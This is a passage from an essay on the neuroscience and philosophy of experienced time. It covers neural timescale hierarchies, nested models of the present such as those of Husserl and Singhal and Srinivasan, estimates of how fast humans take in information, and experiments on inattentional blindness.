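A region's sensitivity to the past might come simply from sluggishness. The *intrinsic neural timescale* measures how long a region's own activity stays correlated with itself. To find it, experimenters count how often a neuron fires in successive short intervals, over many repetitions, and correlate the count in one interval with the count in a later one. The correlation usually falls off roughly exponentially with the gap Δt between the two:

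correlation = e^(−Δt/τ)

The number τ is the timescale. If τ is 100 milliseconds, the correlation drops to 14% after 200 milliseconds, but if τ is 300 milliseconds, it is still 51% at that point.

Murray and colleagues (2014), in *A hierarchy of intrinsic timescales across primate cortex*, applied this measure to single neurons in monkeys and found that it increases along the cortical hierarchy. *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* describes timescales as short in sensory areas, intermediate in association cortex and long in prefrontal cortex, and notes that researchers have also found this pattern with electrodes on the brain and with fMRI. *Neuronal timescales are functionally dynamic and shaped by cortical microarchitecture* reports the same gradient from electrodes in 106 human patients at rest, though these timescales were about ten times shorter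 than those of firing neurons. The order of the regions therefore seems more reliable than the exact timescale measured in any one of them.

Even the order can depend on the analysis. *Signatures of hierarchical temporal processing in the mouse visual system* finds a hierarchy in recordings of spontaneous activity where the team that made the recordings had found none. The results probably differ because the curve was fitted over different ranges of time gaps. The hierarchy disappears when the fit includes only gaps up to some value below one second. It is stable with longer gaps, and it also appears with a method that doesn't assume exponential decay.

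However, the slow decay of a neuron's firing can't by itself explain the windows found with stories. If a neuron has a τ of 300 milliseconds, the correlation between its activity at two moments 12 seconds apart is e^(−40), or about four parts in a billion billion. Something else must carry information across a paragraph, such as activity circulating in a network, changes in the connections between neurons, or retrieval from memory.

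Timescales also vary within each region. *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* notes that they differ between individual neurons, and *Neural populations in the language network differ* (Regev, Casto and colleagues, 2024) reports that window size differs between populations of neurons within the language network. Timescales increase unevenly along the hierarchy. According to *Predicting neuronal dynamics with a delayed gain control model*, windows grow by only about 30% from primary visual cortex to the areas just beyond V3, while receptive fields more than double in size from primary visual cortex to V3.

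### Events in brain activity

The windows of different regions are always nested because they all end at the present moment. The last second lies within the last ten seconds, even for a brain listening to static. To find out whether the brain treats short *events* as parts of long ones, we need boundaries that could fail to line up, like the ones viewers mark by pressing a button.

Baldassano and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering event structure in continuous narrative perception and memory*, looked for such boundaries in the brain activity itself. They modeled each region's pattern of activity as staying roughly constant during an event and then shifting to a new pattern. For a given number of events, an algorithm finds the boundaries that best fit the recording, without any information about what happens in the film. The researchers can then compare different numbers of events to see which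 fits best. Events were shorter in sensory regions than in higher regions.

If a region's activity changes slowly for any reason, the model will divide it into long events, even if the person is staring at a blank wall. Finding long events may therefore be just another way of finding slow activity. So the length of the events is weaker evidence than their timing, meaning whether the shifts between them coincide with changes in the story.

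The event lengths aren't fixed either. *Repeated Viewing of a Narrative Movie Changes Event Timescales in The Brain* found stable events in many regions, but in others they changed as people got to know the film. When the clip was intact, some visual and auditory regions came to divide it more finely, while the inferior frontal cortex and other anterior regions came to divide it more coarsely. When the scenes were in a new random order each time, this pattern largely disappeared, and most of the changes were towards longer events. These results still fit a hierarchy of regions, but the length of a region's events may depend partly on what the viewer already knows.

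In his retrospective, *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context* (2025), Hasson lists replications of the hierarchy with several recording techniques and in humans, other primates and rodents. He leaves open whether genes determine the hierarchy or brains acquire it by learning how the world changes at many scales. If brains acquire it, perception would be nested partly because the world is, which was the simple explanation considered earlier.

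### Clock time or the length of the unit

A seven-second window might be a fixed length of time or the length of one sentence. Changing the speed of the speech can show which. Lerner and colleagues predicted in 2011 that windows would follow units such as sentences, not seconds, reasoning that a sentence spoken at a third of its normal speed is still easy to understand.

In *Temporal scaling of neural responses to compressed and dilated natural speech* (2014), people heard a story at different speeds. The researchers stretched or compressed the recorded brain activity to test whether it matched activity at the normal speed. It did, both in early auditory cortex and in regions for language and narrative, at speeds people could follow.

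Work on auditory cortex seems to contradict this. The human study by Norman-Haignere and colleagues found that the windows depend mainly on clock time, and *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information* reports the same for single neurons in ferrets. The experimenters played speech and ferret calls at half and double speed without changing the pitch. They concentrated on a region beyond primary auditory cortex, where they thought flexible windows were most likely, but the windows stayed the same length.

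The two sets of results are compatible, because a stretched response doesn't imply a stretched window. If early auditory cortex always depends on the last 100 milliseconds of sound, its activity at half speed would be a slowed copy of the original, because the sounds arrive half as fast. A window that doubled to 200 milliseconds would also give a slowed copy, and the 2011 experiment took only one fMRI image every 1.5 seconds, which is too slow to distinguish the two.

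The comparison is more informative for regions with long windows. At half speed, a 38-second paragraph lasts 76 seconds. A region with a fixed 38-second window would have lost the first half by the end of the paragraph, so its response should differ from the one at normal speed. If the response is instead a slowed copy of the normal one, the window has probably stretched with the paragraph. On this reading, windows in auditory cortex depend on clock time, while those in regions concerned with language and stories depend more on units such as paragraphs. But the fMRI match doesn't measure window length directly, and the change from one kind of region to the other is presumably gradual.

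The speed can change only within limits, and the range is tiny compared with that of von Baer's imagined observers. *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations* notes that people understand moderately compressed speech perfectly, but their performance drops sharply beyond a certain point. Inserting short silences helps, although the speech sounds stay compressed and the listener gains only time. One would expect this if some early stage needs a fixed amount of clock time for each chunk of speech. *Phase Alignment of Low-Frequency Neural Activity to the Amplitude Envelope of Speech* suggests that neurons which respond to sudden increases in loudness need a moment to recover before they can respond again. Listeners in that study adapted at once to speech slowed down threefold.

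Flexible perception may not require flexible time windows at every stage of processing. In *Time-Warp–Invariant Neuronal Processing*, Gütig and Sompolinsky (2009) propose a mechanism inside auditory neurons that would let the brain recognise a word at different speaking rates.

### Slow states that govern fast ones

Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston (2008), in *A Hierarchy of Time-Scales and the Brain*, propose a mathematical model of how regions with different windows work together. Slow states at one level set the parameters of faster changes at the level below. In this model, the brain has to infer the slow causes from the fast changes that reach the senses.

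A siren whose pitch wobbles up and down is a simple example (invented here, and much simpler than their model):

pitch(t) = p₀ + a · sin φ(t)

dφ/dt = 2π · f(t)

The fast state is the phase φ, which is the siren's position in its wobble. The slow state *f* is the number of wobbles per second, which might fall from 2 to 1 over twenty seconds as the siren runs down. A listener hears only the pitch. She can use an estimate of *f* to predict the pitch a moment later, and if her prediction keeps running ahead of the sound, *f* must be lower than she thought. She can't estimate *f* from a single instant, because a siren that wobbles fast and one that wobbles slowly can have the same pitch at that instant.

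In this model the slow, large-scale state describes the path that the fast, small-scale state takes, rather as knowing that someone is telling a joke affects how you hear each sentence. The slow state isn't an average of the fast one. Averaged over many wobbles, the pitch is p₀ at any speed, so averaging would remove what *f* describes. In Simon's building, by contrast, the slow variable was the average temperature of each room.

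*Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event based time scales* describes how a brain might implement this. Each level sends predictions down to the next faster one, and the faster level sends back the error. Lerner and colleagues add that regions with longer windows should then predict further ahead, though their experiment didn't test this.

The scrambling results are what one would expect from the model, and *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference* cites them as evidence for a hierarchy of timescales. But they don't favour this model over simpler ones. A chain of regions that each just accumulate the previous region's output would also have windows that grow along the chain, without any predictions or signals going back down. To support this model specifically, an experiment would have to show that the fast level responds differently when the slow context changes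 but the fast input stays the same. fMRI shows little sign of this in early auditory cortex, which responded in much the same way to a sentence wherever it came in the story.

### Information held and information experienced

While someone listens to a story, different parts of her brain depend on the last fraction of a second, the current sentence and the events of the last half minute, so her brain holds information from several nested spans at the same time. The methods described here can't establish that she experiences all of it together. They measure one region at a time, and a set of regions with different windows could resemble the phonetician and the secretary. The regions do exchange signals, but that doesn't settle the question, because the secretary also exchanges signals with whoever sends her the summaries.

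Regions with long windows may not hold all of this information continuously. *The human brain reactivates context-specific past information at event boundaries* (Hahamy, Dubossarsky and Behrens, 2023) reports that people following a narrative reactivate patterns from relevant earlier events when one event ends and the next begins. The reactivation occurs in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the default mode network, which includes many of the regions with the longest windows. If those regions retrieve past information when it is relevant, their response at a boundary depends on events from minutes ago that they may not have been holding in between. In a scrambling experiment, this would still count as a long window.

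Hasson sees no sharp line here, because he regards memory as part of what every region does, not as a separate store. He notes that links with the hippocampus can extend the context of a response to days or even years. This may be a sensible view of memory, but it makes the window a poor guide to how long an experience spans. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte illustrate the problem with a person who imagines a face not seen for years. Even if the visual regions involved have a window that long, nobody would conclude that all the intervening years are part of the present experience.

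Past information can also be present in a different form from the one it had at the time. *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory* examined brain activity in people following stories about weddings, each with several rituals. Medial occipital regions, at the back of the brain, represented the previous ritual along with the current one. But the pattern for a past ritual was anticorrelated with the pattern for that ritual while it was happening, so activity was now relatively low where it had been relatively high. This would be a good way to keep the previous and current rituals distinct, and it fits the fact that people who remember the previous ritual don't see it as still happening. The recordings don't show whether the previous ritual was part of people's experience of the current one, as the start of a sentence seems to be when we hear its last word,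 or whether it affected them without being experienced.

One scrambling study is about experience. In *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences*, Fairhall, Albi and Melcher (2014) cut film clips into pieces of various lengths and found that the clips became markedly harder to follow when the pieces were 2 to 3 seconds long. Low-level visual differences couldn't explain this change in difficulty, although they could explain the others. They connect the result with a proposal that the brain integrates information over 2 to 3 seconds and that this underlies our sense of the present. But they measured how hard the clips were to follow, which is different from how present they seemed. Someone who walks in halfway through a thriller may follow almost nothing, but what is on the screen seems no less present to her.

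## Singhal and Srinivasan's three nested spans of experienced time

Suppose a doorbell goes ding-dong, and one person hears only the ding while another hears only the dong. One experience follows another, but nobody hears one sound follow another. The same would be true of a single listener whose experience at each instant contained only the sound of that instant. Having experiences one after another is therefore not enough to experience succession. If a single experience contained both sounds without any order, she would hear a chord instead.

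People seem to perceive some succession directly. You can see the second hand of a clock move, but you can only infer that the hour hand has moved. The *specious present*, a term the psychologist William James made famous in 1890, is the short stretch of time that a person seems to experience as now. Estimates of its length often fall between 2 and 6 seconds.

Much of the current philosophical debate, according to Hoerl, in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, is between three models:

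- On the *cinematic* model, experience is a series of snapshots, like the frames of a film. In some versions a snapshot can indicate motion, as a speedometer shows a speed at an instant.
- On the *extensional* model, experience itself takes time. Hearing the ding-dong lasts as long as the ding-dong.
- On the *retentional* model, an experience is momentary but represents a stretch of time.

The philosopher Edmund Husserl developed the retentional model in lectures published in 1928. A melody shows how it works. "Three Blind Mice" begins with the notes E, D and C. When C sounds, the listener has what Husserl calls a *primal impression* of C. She also has a *retention* of D as just past, which contains a retention of E as further past. A retention isn't an echo, or she would hear D clash with C. Nor is it ordinary recollection, in which she would run through the tune again. Finally, she has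 a *protention*, an expectation of how the tune will go on, which she may notice only if the pianist stops after "blind". Her state while C sounds is roughly

impression(C) + retention(D, retention(E)) + protention(next note)

The brackets place E inside the retention of D because E came earlier, but the multiscale view needs the kind of nesting in which a note is inside a phrase because it is part of the phrase. Husserl's structure explains how the listener hears the notes in order, but it doesn't by itself explain how the listener hears them as one phrase.

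### Three models at three speeds

In *Time and time again*, Singhal and Srinivasan (2021) propose a nested hierarchy of timescales that accommodates all three models. Singhal (2023) develops the hierarchy further in his doctoral thesis, *Temporal properties of consciousness*. He thinks supporters of the three models have been talking past each other because they rely on evidence from different timescales.

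| Level | Span | Model | Does its content have duration? | Do people experience it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30–50 milliseconds | Cinematic | No | No |
| Middle | 300–500 milliseconds | Extensional | Yes | Yes |
| Slow | 3–5 seconds | Retentional | No | Only through the middle level |

The fast figure is roughly how far apart two brief stimuli must be for people to say which came first. The middle figure comes from work by the vision scientist Michael Herzog and his colleagues on how long the brain takes to integrate what it sees. The slow figure comes from earlier estimates of the psychological present. Other researchers have set the levels differently. Ernst Pöppel proposed only the fast and slow levels, Varela put his middle level at 100 milliseconds, and Carlos Montemayor and Marc Wittmann chose 250 milliseconds, 3 seconds and 30 seconds.

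The longest span is 60 to 170 times the shortest. That is enough to cover everything from a consonant to a breath group, but not a ten-minute talk, and Singhal explicitly limits the framework to about 5 seconds.

The last column of the table matters most for the multiscale view. Singhal holds that people are directly conscious only of the middle level. The fast level is too quick to grasp, and the slow one contains concepts, which people can experience only as percepts or images at the middle level. When the listener in the earlier example hears "shelf", her middle level covers little more than that word. She still has the concept "cat", but on this account she doesn't experience the concept itself. Elsewhere in the thesis he writes that any moment of experience involves content developing at several timescales, so he may intend a stronger claim.

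If the table is right, though, the framework favours the extensional model. An extensionalist can accept that the brain updates quickly below the level of experience and holds concepts above that level. A follower of Husserl would object that a retained note is part of what one hears, and that treating it as a concept abandons the retentional model.

### How the levels affect one another

In the change-blindness experiments that Singhal describes, a picture appears for 100 milliseconds, the screen goes blank for 80, and the picture returns for 100 with something changed. The sequence repeats, and people may need several seconds to find even an obvious change. He conjectures that the blank interrupts the fast level and splits what the middle level would otherwise join. The slow level keeps track of which parts of the picture the viewer has already checked.

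Influence also runs the other way. In the silencing illusion, a ring of dots keeps changing colour. The changes are easy to see while the ring is still, but when it rotates, the dots seem to keep their colours. Singhal interprets this as the middle level prioritising the movement of the whole ring over changes in its parts. For the slow level, he uses experiments in which people look for two targets in a rapid stream of pictures and often miss the second if it comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the first. They miss it more often when both targets are faces showing the same emotion, and less often when the first target predicts the second.

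If the levels are distinct, time can seem distorted at one and normal at another. For example, Singhal expects that a circle with a 9 on it may seem to last longer than one with a 1 on it, while the viewer's threshold for seeing flicker stays the same. An older experiment by the neuroscientist David Eagleman fits this pattern. He dropped people from a tower into a net, each wearing a small wrist screen that flickered at about the limit of what they could make out. They overestimated how long they had fallen but read the screen no better than usual. Fear evidently lengthened the judged duration without shortening anything like Alyushin's frames. However, Eagleman distinguished the two kinds of distortion without this framework, so his result isn't evidence for three levels rather than two.

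Singhal suggests that the fast and middle levels correspond to the brain's gamma and theta rhythms, and that there is no conscious visual experience unless the two are coupled. But the fast level's cycle of 30 to 50 milliseconds repeats 20 to 33 times a second, which neuroscientists mostly call beta, and the middle level's cycle of 300 to 500 milliseconds repeats two or three times a second, which they call delta. He also says that the role of brain rhythms has been heavily criticized and that the framework doesn't depend on this mechanism, so a failed test of the prediction would not count against the three levels.

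He supports the levels with more than thirty findings from other people's research, and acknowledges the risk of cherry-picking. On a logarithmic scale, the three spans cover 30% of the range from 30 milliseconds to 5 seconds, so if the brain's integration times were spread evenly over that range, three in ten would fall within one of the spans by chance. To show that the actual proportion is higher, someone would have to compile a list of findings without the spans in mind.

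Singhal also uses findings that fall in the gaps between levels. The stopped-clock illusion, in which the second hand seems to stick when you first glance at it, involves a delay of about 120 to 150 milliseconds. He places it between the fast and middle levels because, he says, the delay is half the width of the middle one. But the middle level is 300 to 500 milliseconds wide, and half of that is 150 to 250.

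### Singhal's own experiments

Singhal and Srinivasan have since run three sets of experiments. In one, 24 people looked at a square divided by an irregular line, with 16 dots on each side. The dots flickered 2, 4, 8 or 16 times a second. The side with the slower flicker tended to look nearer, and the effect grew with the difference between the two rates. A companion experiment used Rubin's drawing, which looks like either a vase or two faces. People judged which of two dots in the middle of the drawing had flashed first, and were more accurate when they saw that region as background.

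Fast flicker makes a region look like background, and seeing it as background sharpens a person's sense of time there. Singhal concludes that visual representations have temporal properties of their own. But as he notes, other researchers had already found evidence for both effects. They explained them by two pathways in the visual system, one better at rapid change and the other at fine detail, so the effects don't require a hierarchy of three levels.

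Another set of experiments used the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. People estimated how long a bar took to cross the screen, and gave shorter estimates when the cube had flipped during the crossing. In a second version, they didn't report flips, and the experimenters inferred them from violations of the cube's geometry. Singhal thinks awareness lapses briefly during a flip, which leaves less experience to fill the interval. The shorter estimates could also arise because a flip divides the interval into two events, and people generally judge eventful intervals to be shorter. Singhal supports his explanation with a separate demonstration in which viewers fail to notice things inside the cube around the moment it flips.

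Even if he is right about the lapse, the estimates in the cube experiments are judgements of duration and don't measure how long a stretch seems present. Bellingrath (2024), in *The emergence of subjective temporality*, distinguishes such judgements from the width of the present moment and from how fast time seems to pass.

The last set of experiments tests the hierarchy more directly. It uses *continuous flash suppression*, in which one eye sees a target image while bright flickering patterns shown to the other eye keep the target out of awareness. Singhal varied the flicker rate in four experiments, each with a different task, and reports that different rates interfered with different tasks. We would expect this if different kinds of content enter awareness at different speeds. But it doesn't show that the contents form a hierarchy within one experience, because four independent processes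 could produce the same result.

### When later events change earlier ones

Colour phi is a difficulty for the extensional model. In this illusion, a red spot seems to turn green on its way to a place where a green light hasn't yet come on. An experience that runs alongside the events can't include the green before the green light appears. Singhal counts such *postdictive* effects against extensional models, although his own middle level is extensional. He suggests that frames at the fast level are nested in a continuous process at the middle one. This might explain why the movement seems smooth, but not why the green is experienced before the green light comes on.

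Herzog's group in Lausanne has studied effects that last longer. In its experiments, a vertical line appears in the centre of a screen, followed by pairs of lines further and further out, which viewers see as two streams spreading apart. The later lines make the central one invisible. If the lower half of the central line is shifted slightly to one side, viewers see the same shift in the later lines, although these are straight. If one of the later lines is shifted the opposite way, the two shifts combine. *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* notes that viewers can't report the two shifts separately.

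Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, found that shifts can combine in this way over as much as 450 milliseconds, depending on the viewer. Shifts combine only if they fall within the same window, which opens when the display begins. Even shifts close together in time and space stay separate if they fall in different windows. A window is also hard to interrupt. When Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, showed viewers another object, such as a ring, while the lines were spreading, the shifts still combined.

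Singhal and Srinivasan based their level of 300 to 500 milliseconds partly on earlier work by Herzog and his colleagues, so that group's window of up to 450 milliseconds isn't independent confirmation of it. Herzog's group also interprets the span as a period of unconscious processing that ends in a percept, whereas Singhal and Srinivasan interpret it as the span over which experience itself extends.

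The viewers' reports seem to favour Herzog's interpretation for the shifts. If their experience extended through the window in step with the display, they should see a shift one way and then the other, but they don't. They do, however, see the lines move outwards in the right order. A single window can apparently preserve one kind of order and lose another, which makes it hard to say simply that experience does or doesn't have duration at this level.

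The time at which experience begins is harder to determine. *Invisibility and interpretation* reports that consciousness doesn't emerge before 420 milliseconds, based on work with magnetic pulses applied to the brain. If a pulse can still change what people finally report at that point, the brain's answer isn't yet final. But they might have had an earlier experience that they no longer remember. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought no evidence could confirm or exclude this possibility.

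The length of a window may not be constant either. It varies between viewers, and *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration* attributes it to the amount of processing a display requires. In the model from *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment*, it depends on how long a run of conspicuous stimuli lasts. A middle level whose length changes with the task may still be real, but its range in milliseconds would then reflect the experiments as much as the observer.

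### Whether the present lasts three seconds

Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, think that most theories of consciousness cover far too short a timespan. In a review of eight theories that they draw on, only the temporo-spatial theory explicitly includes integration over seconds or minutes. The others concentrate on the few hundred milliseconds after a stimulus. Global workspace theory, for instance, is about the moment when a content becomes widely available, and integrated information theory has a similarly short timescale. Kent and Wittmann attribute this focus to experiments that mostly use brief stimuli to find out when people become aware of something, without measuring how long they stay aware of it.

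Singhal and Srinivasan distinguish *functional moments*, which last about 250 milliseconds and are unconscious, from *experienced moments*, which last one to three seconds and contain several functional moments in order. Someone listening to the Beatles hears "Hey" and "Jude" as separate words and also as one phrase. A theory that explains how each word becomes conscious still has to explain the phrase. To study longer spans, they recommend experiments in which people simply wait for something to happen. They also ask what a person experiences during the brain activity that continues for another 1,500 milliseconds after a stimulus has become conscious.

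Kent and Wittmann's complaint about the theories is fair, and it also applies to parts of Singhal and Srinivasan's framework. They would place much or all of the middle level below consciousness, and put conscious experience at roughly the scale where the framework has only concepts.

They argue less convincingly that anyone who says the experience of time only *seems* to have duration must also deny that time exists. A theorist can agree with Dennett and Kinsbourne that a brief brain state represents a longer stretch of time and still believe that time exists.

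The evidence for a present of about three seconds comes from several sources. People tap in time with a beat most accurately when the taps are no more than 3 seconds apart, and they group sequences of beats into units of similar length. The Necker cube also tends to flip every few seconds. The psychologist Peter White reviewed such evidence in 2017 and concluded that it doesn't support a single present. *The extended present* (White, 2021) summarises the review's finding that average integration times differ between domains, which suggests many local processes, each with its own timing. White adds that the cube's flipping probably has its own visual explanation, unrelated to the present.

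Singhal and Srinivasan accept that one timescale can't explain everything, and propose three. White's objection applies to these too, unless integration times from different domains cluster within the three spans.

White defines the present by how information is connected, not by how long it lasts. In his example, the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the listener hears the eighth chord in the context of the seven before it. If she rubs her arm during those seven chords, the feeling may still be in her working memory, but it doesn't affect how the eighth chord sounds. Similarly, a list of random digits held in working memory isn't part of what White calls the *extended present*, because the digits aren't related to one another. Items in the extended present form a hierarchy, with each marked for order and duration, and all the marks exist at the same time.

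Of these accounts, this one comes closest to experienced nesting, because it separates the parts of a whole from things that merely happen at the same time, like a refrigerator's hum during a sentence. A fixed three-second window would include both the chords and the arm. But White describes the earlier chords as no longer perceived. They provide context for the eighth chord, and his account doesn't require the listener to experience them along with it.

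### Vrobel's length and depth of time

Vrobel (2008), in *Time Slows Down in Nows Deprived of Their Anticipatory Faculty*, describes the present as a fractal set of nested Nows, with the same structure of retentions and protentions at every scale. Vrobel distinguishes the *length* of time, which consists of successive events, from its *depth*, which consists of events nested within one another. Eight notes played in a row have length, while a note within a bar within a phrase has depth because all three are going on at once. Vrobel connects the apparent speed of time with the rate at which an observer generates depth.

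The distinction is useful because it separates a long experience from a deeply nested one. A steady five-second tone is long but has almost no depth. Unlike length, which is measured in seconds, depth has no unit. The number of nestings in a tune depends on whether the analyst counts half-bars, bars, phrases or all of them, so almost any result could fit unless the analyst decides in advance what to count.

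One could hold the count fixed by playing people the same notes over the same total duration, once as a tune and once shuffled, and asking how fast time seemed to pass. The title of Vrobel's paper suggests that time should slow down for the shuffled notes, which are harder to anticipate. But the shuffled notes may also be more boring, so a slower passage of time wouldn't by itself be evidence for depth.

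Singhal and Srinivasan's framework places retention and protention at the slow level, so a better test could check whether faster levels also have expectations. If every level has its own, listeners should notice a syllable that arrives a tenth of a second late even when the sentence gives them no reason to expect it on time. That result would count against confining expectation to the slow level, but it wouldn't specifically support fractal time, because the hierarchical prediction models described earlier also allow expectations at every level.

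### Three levels in one listener

Experiments on temporal order, spreading lines and tapping typically involve different people doing different tasks. Together they may show that humans have processes at three timescales, but they can't show that anyone has one experience with three levels.

Singhal argues from a single experience, in which a clock seems to stop. If your whole awareness froze during the pause, you would resume without noticing any delay. So something in your experience must persist through the pause, on a longer timescale than whatever caused it. This doesn't quite follow, because the brain could register the first tick as longer than the next and produce the impression of a delay afterwards. Nothing in experience would need to persist during the pause.

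A direct test would use one person and one stimulus. Each listener could hear a sentence with two clicks of different pitch hidden in one of its words, 40 milliseconds apart. They would then answer a question about the order of the clicks, the word or the meaning of the sentence, without knowing beforehand which question was coming. If listeners answered as accurately as people told the question in advance, they would have had access to all three scales on a single hearing. If the meaning of the sentence also changed the order in which the clicks seemed to come, the slow level would have affected the fast one within that hearing.

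Success would still be evidence about access, and a defender of the framework could say that the listener directly experienced only the word. Failure would also be ambiguous, because someone following the meaning of a sentence may miss clicks that she could easily have put in order if she had been listening for them.

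## What selective attention discards

*Selective attention* favours some of the available information over the rest. It could make a listener miss the clicks in the test just proposed. The calculation called attention in transformer models, a kind of neural network, is a separate subject. If selective attention removes most of what reaches the senses before anyone experiences it, there may be no rich view across scales to explain. A listener would hear one thing at a time, at one scale. She would believe that she hears the consonant, the word and the argument together only because she finds each one whenever she checks for it.

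The objection depends on the assumptions that little information gets through attention and that nobody experiences the rest. There is good evidence for the first, but it is much harder to find out whether people experience any of the rest.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour uses about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion.

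Their main example is a good typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, which gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because people also take in information slowly when they are only memorizing. In one competitive sport, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record holder who studied one for roughly 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

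To estimate sensory input, Zheng and Meister start with the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to colour and fine detail. Each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. That is roughly a hundred million times the typist's rate.

Attention can't be responsible for all of this. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits a second, so the eye drops over nine tenths of the total before any of it reaches the brain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of 10 million. Adding up the cones also counts much of the same information repeatedly, because neighbouring cones pointed at, say, a white wall send nearly the same signal. Ignoring what doesn't change, which is part of Cottam and Ranson's theory, can reduce the amount further.

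The figure of 10 bits a second depends on choices too. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits the keys, because it doesn't change the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) states the rule of counting only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. The result also depends on how much context one assumes. Zheng and Meister list listening to English at 13 bits a second but speech in 17 languages at 39. The lower figure uses 1 bit per character, which is what English carries for someone who knows much of the preceding text. The higher figure comes from a study that took only the previous syllable into account. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) gets 190 bits a second for reading by giving every character the 8 bits it takes up in a computer. At 1 bit per character, the same reading speed would give 24 bits a second.

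A low information rate is compatible with a wide view and may even depend on one. The more a listener knows about the sentence and the conversation so far, the less new information each sound brings. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down sharply when typing random characters.

Things that change slowly also take very few bits a second to follow. If a listener tracks which of 1,000 topics people are discussing, and the topic changes every five minutes, that takes 10 bits every 300 seconds, or about 0.03 bits a second. Tracking which of eight people is speaking, with a change every ten seconds, takes 0.3 bits a second. Both fit easily within a limit of 10 bits a second, so that limit is a poor argument against experience that spans several timescales, though it does restrict how much of the fine detail a person can use.

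Even this is a limit on behaviour. A typist who smells coffee and feels a draught produces the same page as one who doesn't, so the calculation can't distinguish them. Zheng and Meister reply that the apparent richness of a visual scene is an illusion, "subjective inflation", which arises because we find detail wherever we look. They suggest asking the guests at a dinner party to close their eyes and describe the room. But a guest who can't describe the curtains may have seen them and forgotten, or seen them without putting them into words. Zheng and Meister themselves find it hard to imagine measuring perception over less than a few seconds. They have therefore measured how much people can take in, keep and use.

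According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei argues, with Andrew Pruszynski, that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the estimate convincing for conscious tasks. If he is right, the nervous system as a whole processes information faster than the estimate, but this doesn't make experience any richer.

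### Letters, gorillas and missing colour

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed arrays of letters at people for a twentieth of a second. When he showed three rows of four letters, people could name only four or five, but they often said they had seen more. So just after the letters disappeared, Sperling played a tone whose pitch indicated which row to name. People now named about three of the four letters in that row. They didn't know beforehand which row they would have to name, so about three letters from every row, or nine in all, must have been available when the tone sounded. If the tone came a second later, most of this advantage disappeared.

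Nine letters from a set of 20 consonants carry about 39 bits. At Zheng and Meister's rate, absorbing them would take four seconds, but the flash lasted 0.05 seconds. People still name only a few letters on each trial, so their behaviour remains slow, but their responses to the tone show that they had more letters to choose from.

Other experiments make perception look much poorer. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999) had people watch a film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman walked across the scene for about five seconds, wearing a gorilla suit in some versions and carrying an umbrella in others. Across all versions, 46% of the 192 viewers failed to notice her. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*.

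The gorilla is much bigger than a basketball and stays on the screen longer than a pass, so attention to something small and fast can hide something large and slow. But the gorilla isn't part of the game. Someone counting passes presumably still knows she is watching people play with a ball, the larger event the passes belong to. The experiment is good evidence that attention can remove an unrelated item, like the refrigerator's hum, but weaker evidence that following the parts of something removes the whole.

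People can fail to notice when most of a scene loses its colour. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes a study by Michael Cohen and colleagues (2020) in which people looked around real-world scenes in virtual reality while the headset tracked their eyes. The experimenters kept the colour around the point where each person was looking and gradually removed it from everywhere else. In the most extreme condition, less than 5% of the display was in colour, and almost a third of the people didn't notice. In a second experiment, people deliberately attended to the edges of their vision and still failed to notice when the colour had gone from a large area.

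These people apparently still took the whole scene to be coloured when nearly all of it was grey. This is a problem for experienced nesting, because it means that the impression of a large thing full of small details is poor evidence that the details are there.

In the gorilla experiment, people count as blind to the gorilla if they say they noticed nothing unusual. In five experiments with about 25,000 people, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested how reliable this answer is (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025). In one, a cross appeared for 200 milliseconds and people judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared at the same time, off to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% of people said no. The researchers then told people about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had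 said no, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

They would get this score if about 27% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, or if more of them had a faint idea. People who were confident they had noticed nothing also did better than chance as a group.

In some of the experiments, part of the group was shown no extra item but got the same question. In the fifth experiment, 7% of these people said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those who were shown an extra item. The standard model for such data separates people's ability to detect something from their readiness to say so, and by that model the participants were cautious about saying yes. With the same ability and no bias either way, about 84% would have said yes when the item was there, but more would also have said yes when it wasn't. The share who seem blind would then fall from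 29% to 16%.

Guessing correctly doesn't prove someone experienced the line, because people may be able to use information that never became conscious. And the scores pool thousands of people who answered once each, so we can't use them to draw conclusions about any one person. But the main reason for thinking these people experienced nothing was that they said so, and Nartker and colleagues have weakened that reason considerably.

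### Choosing between large and small

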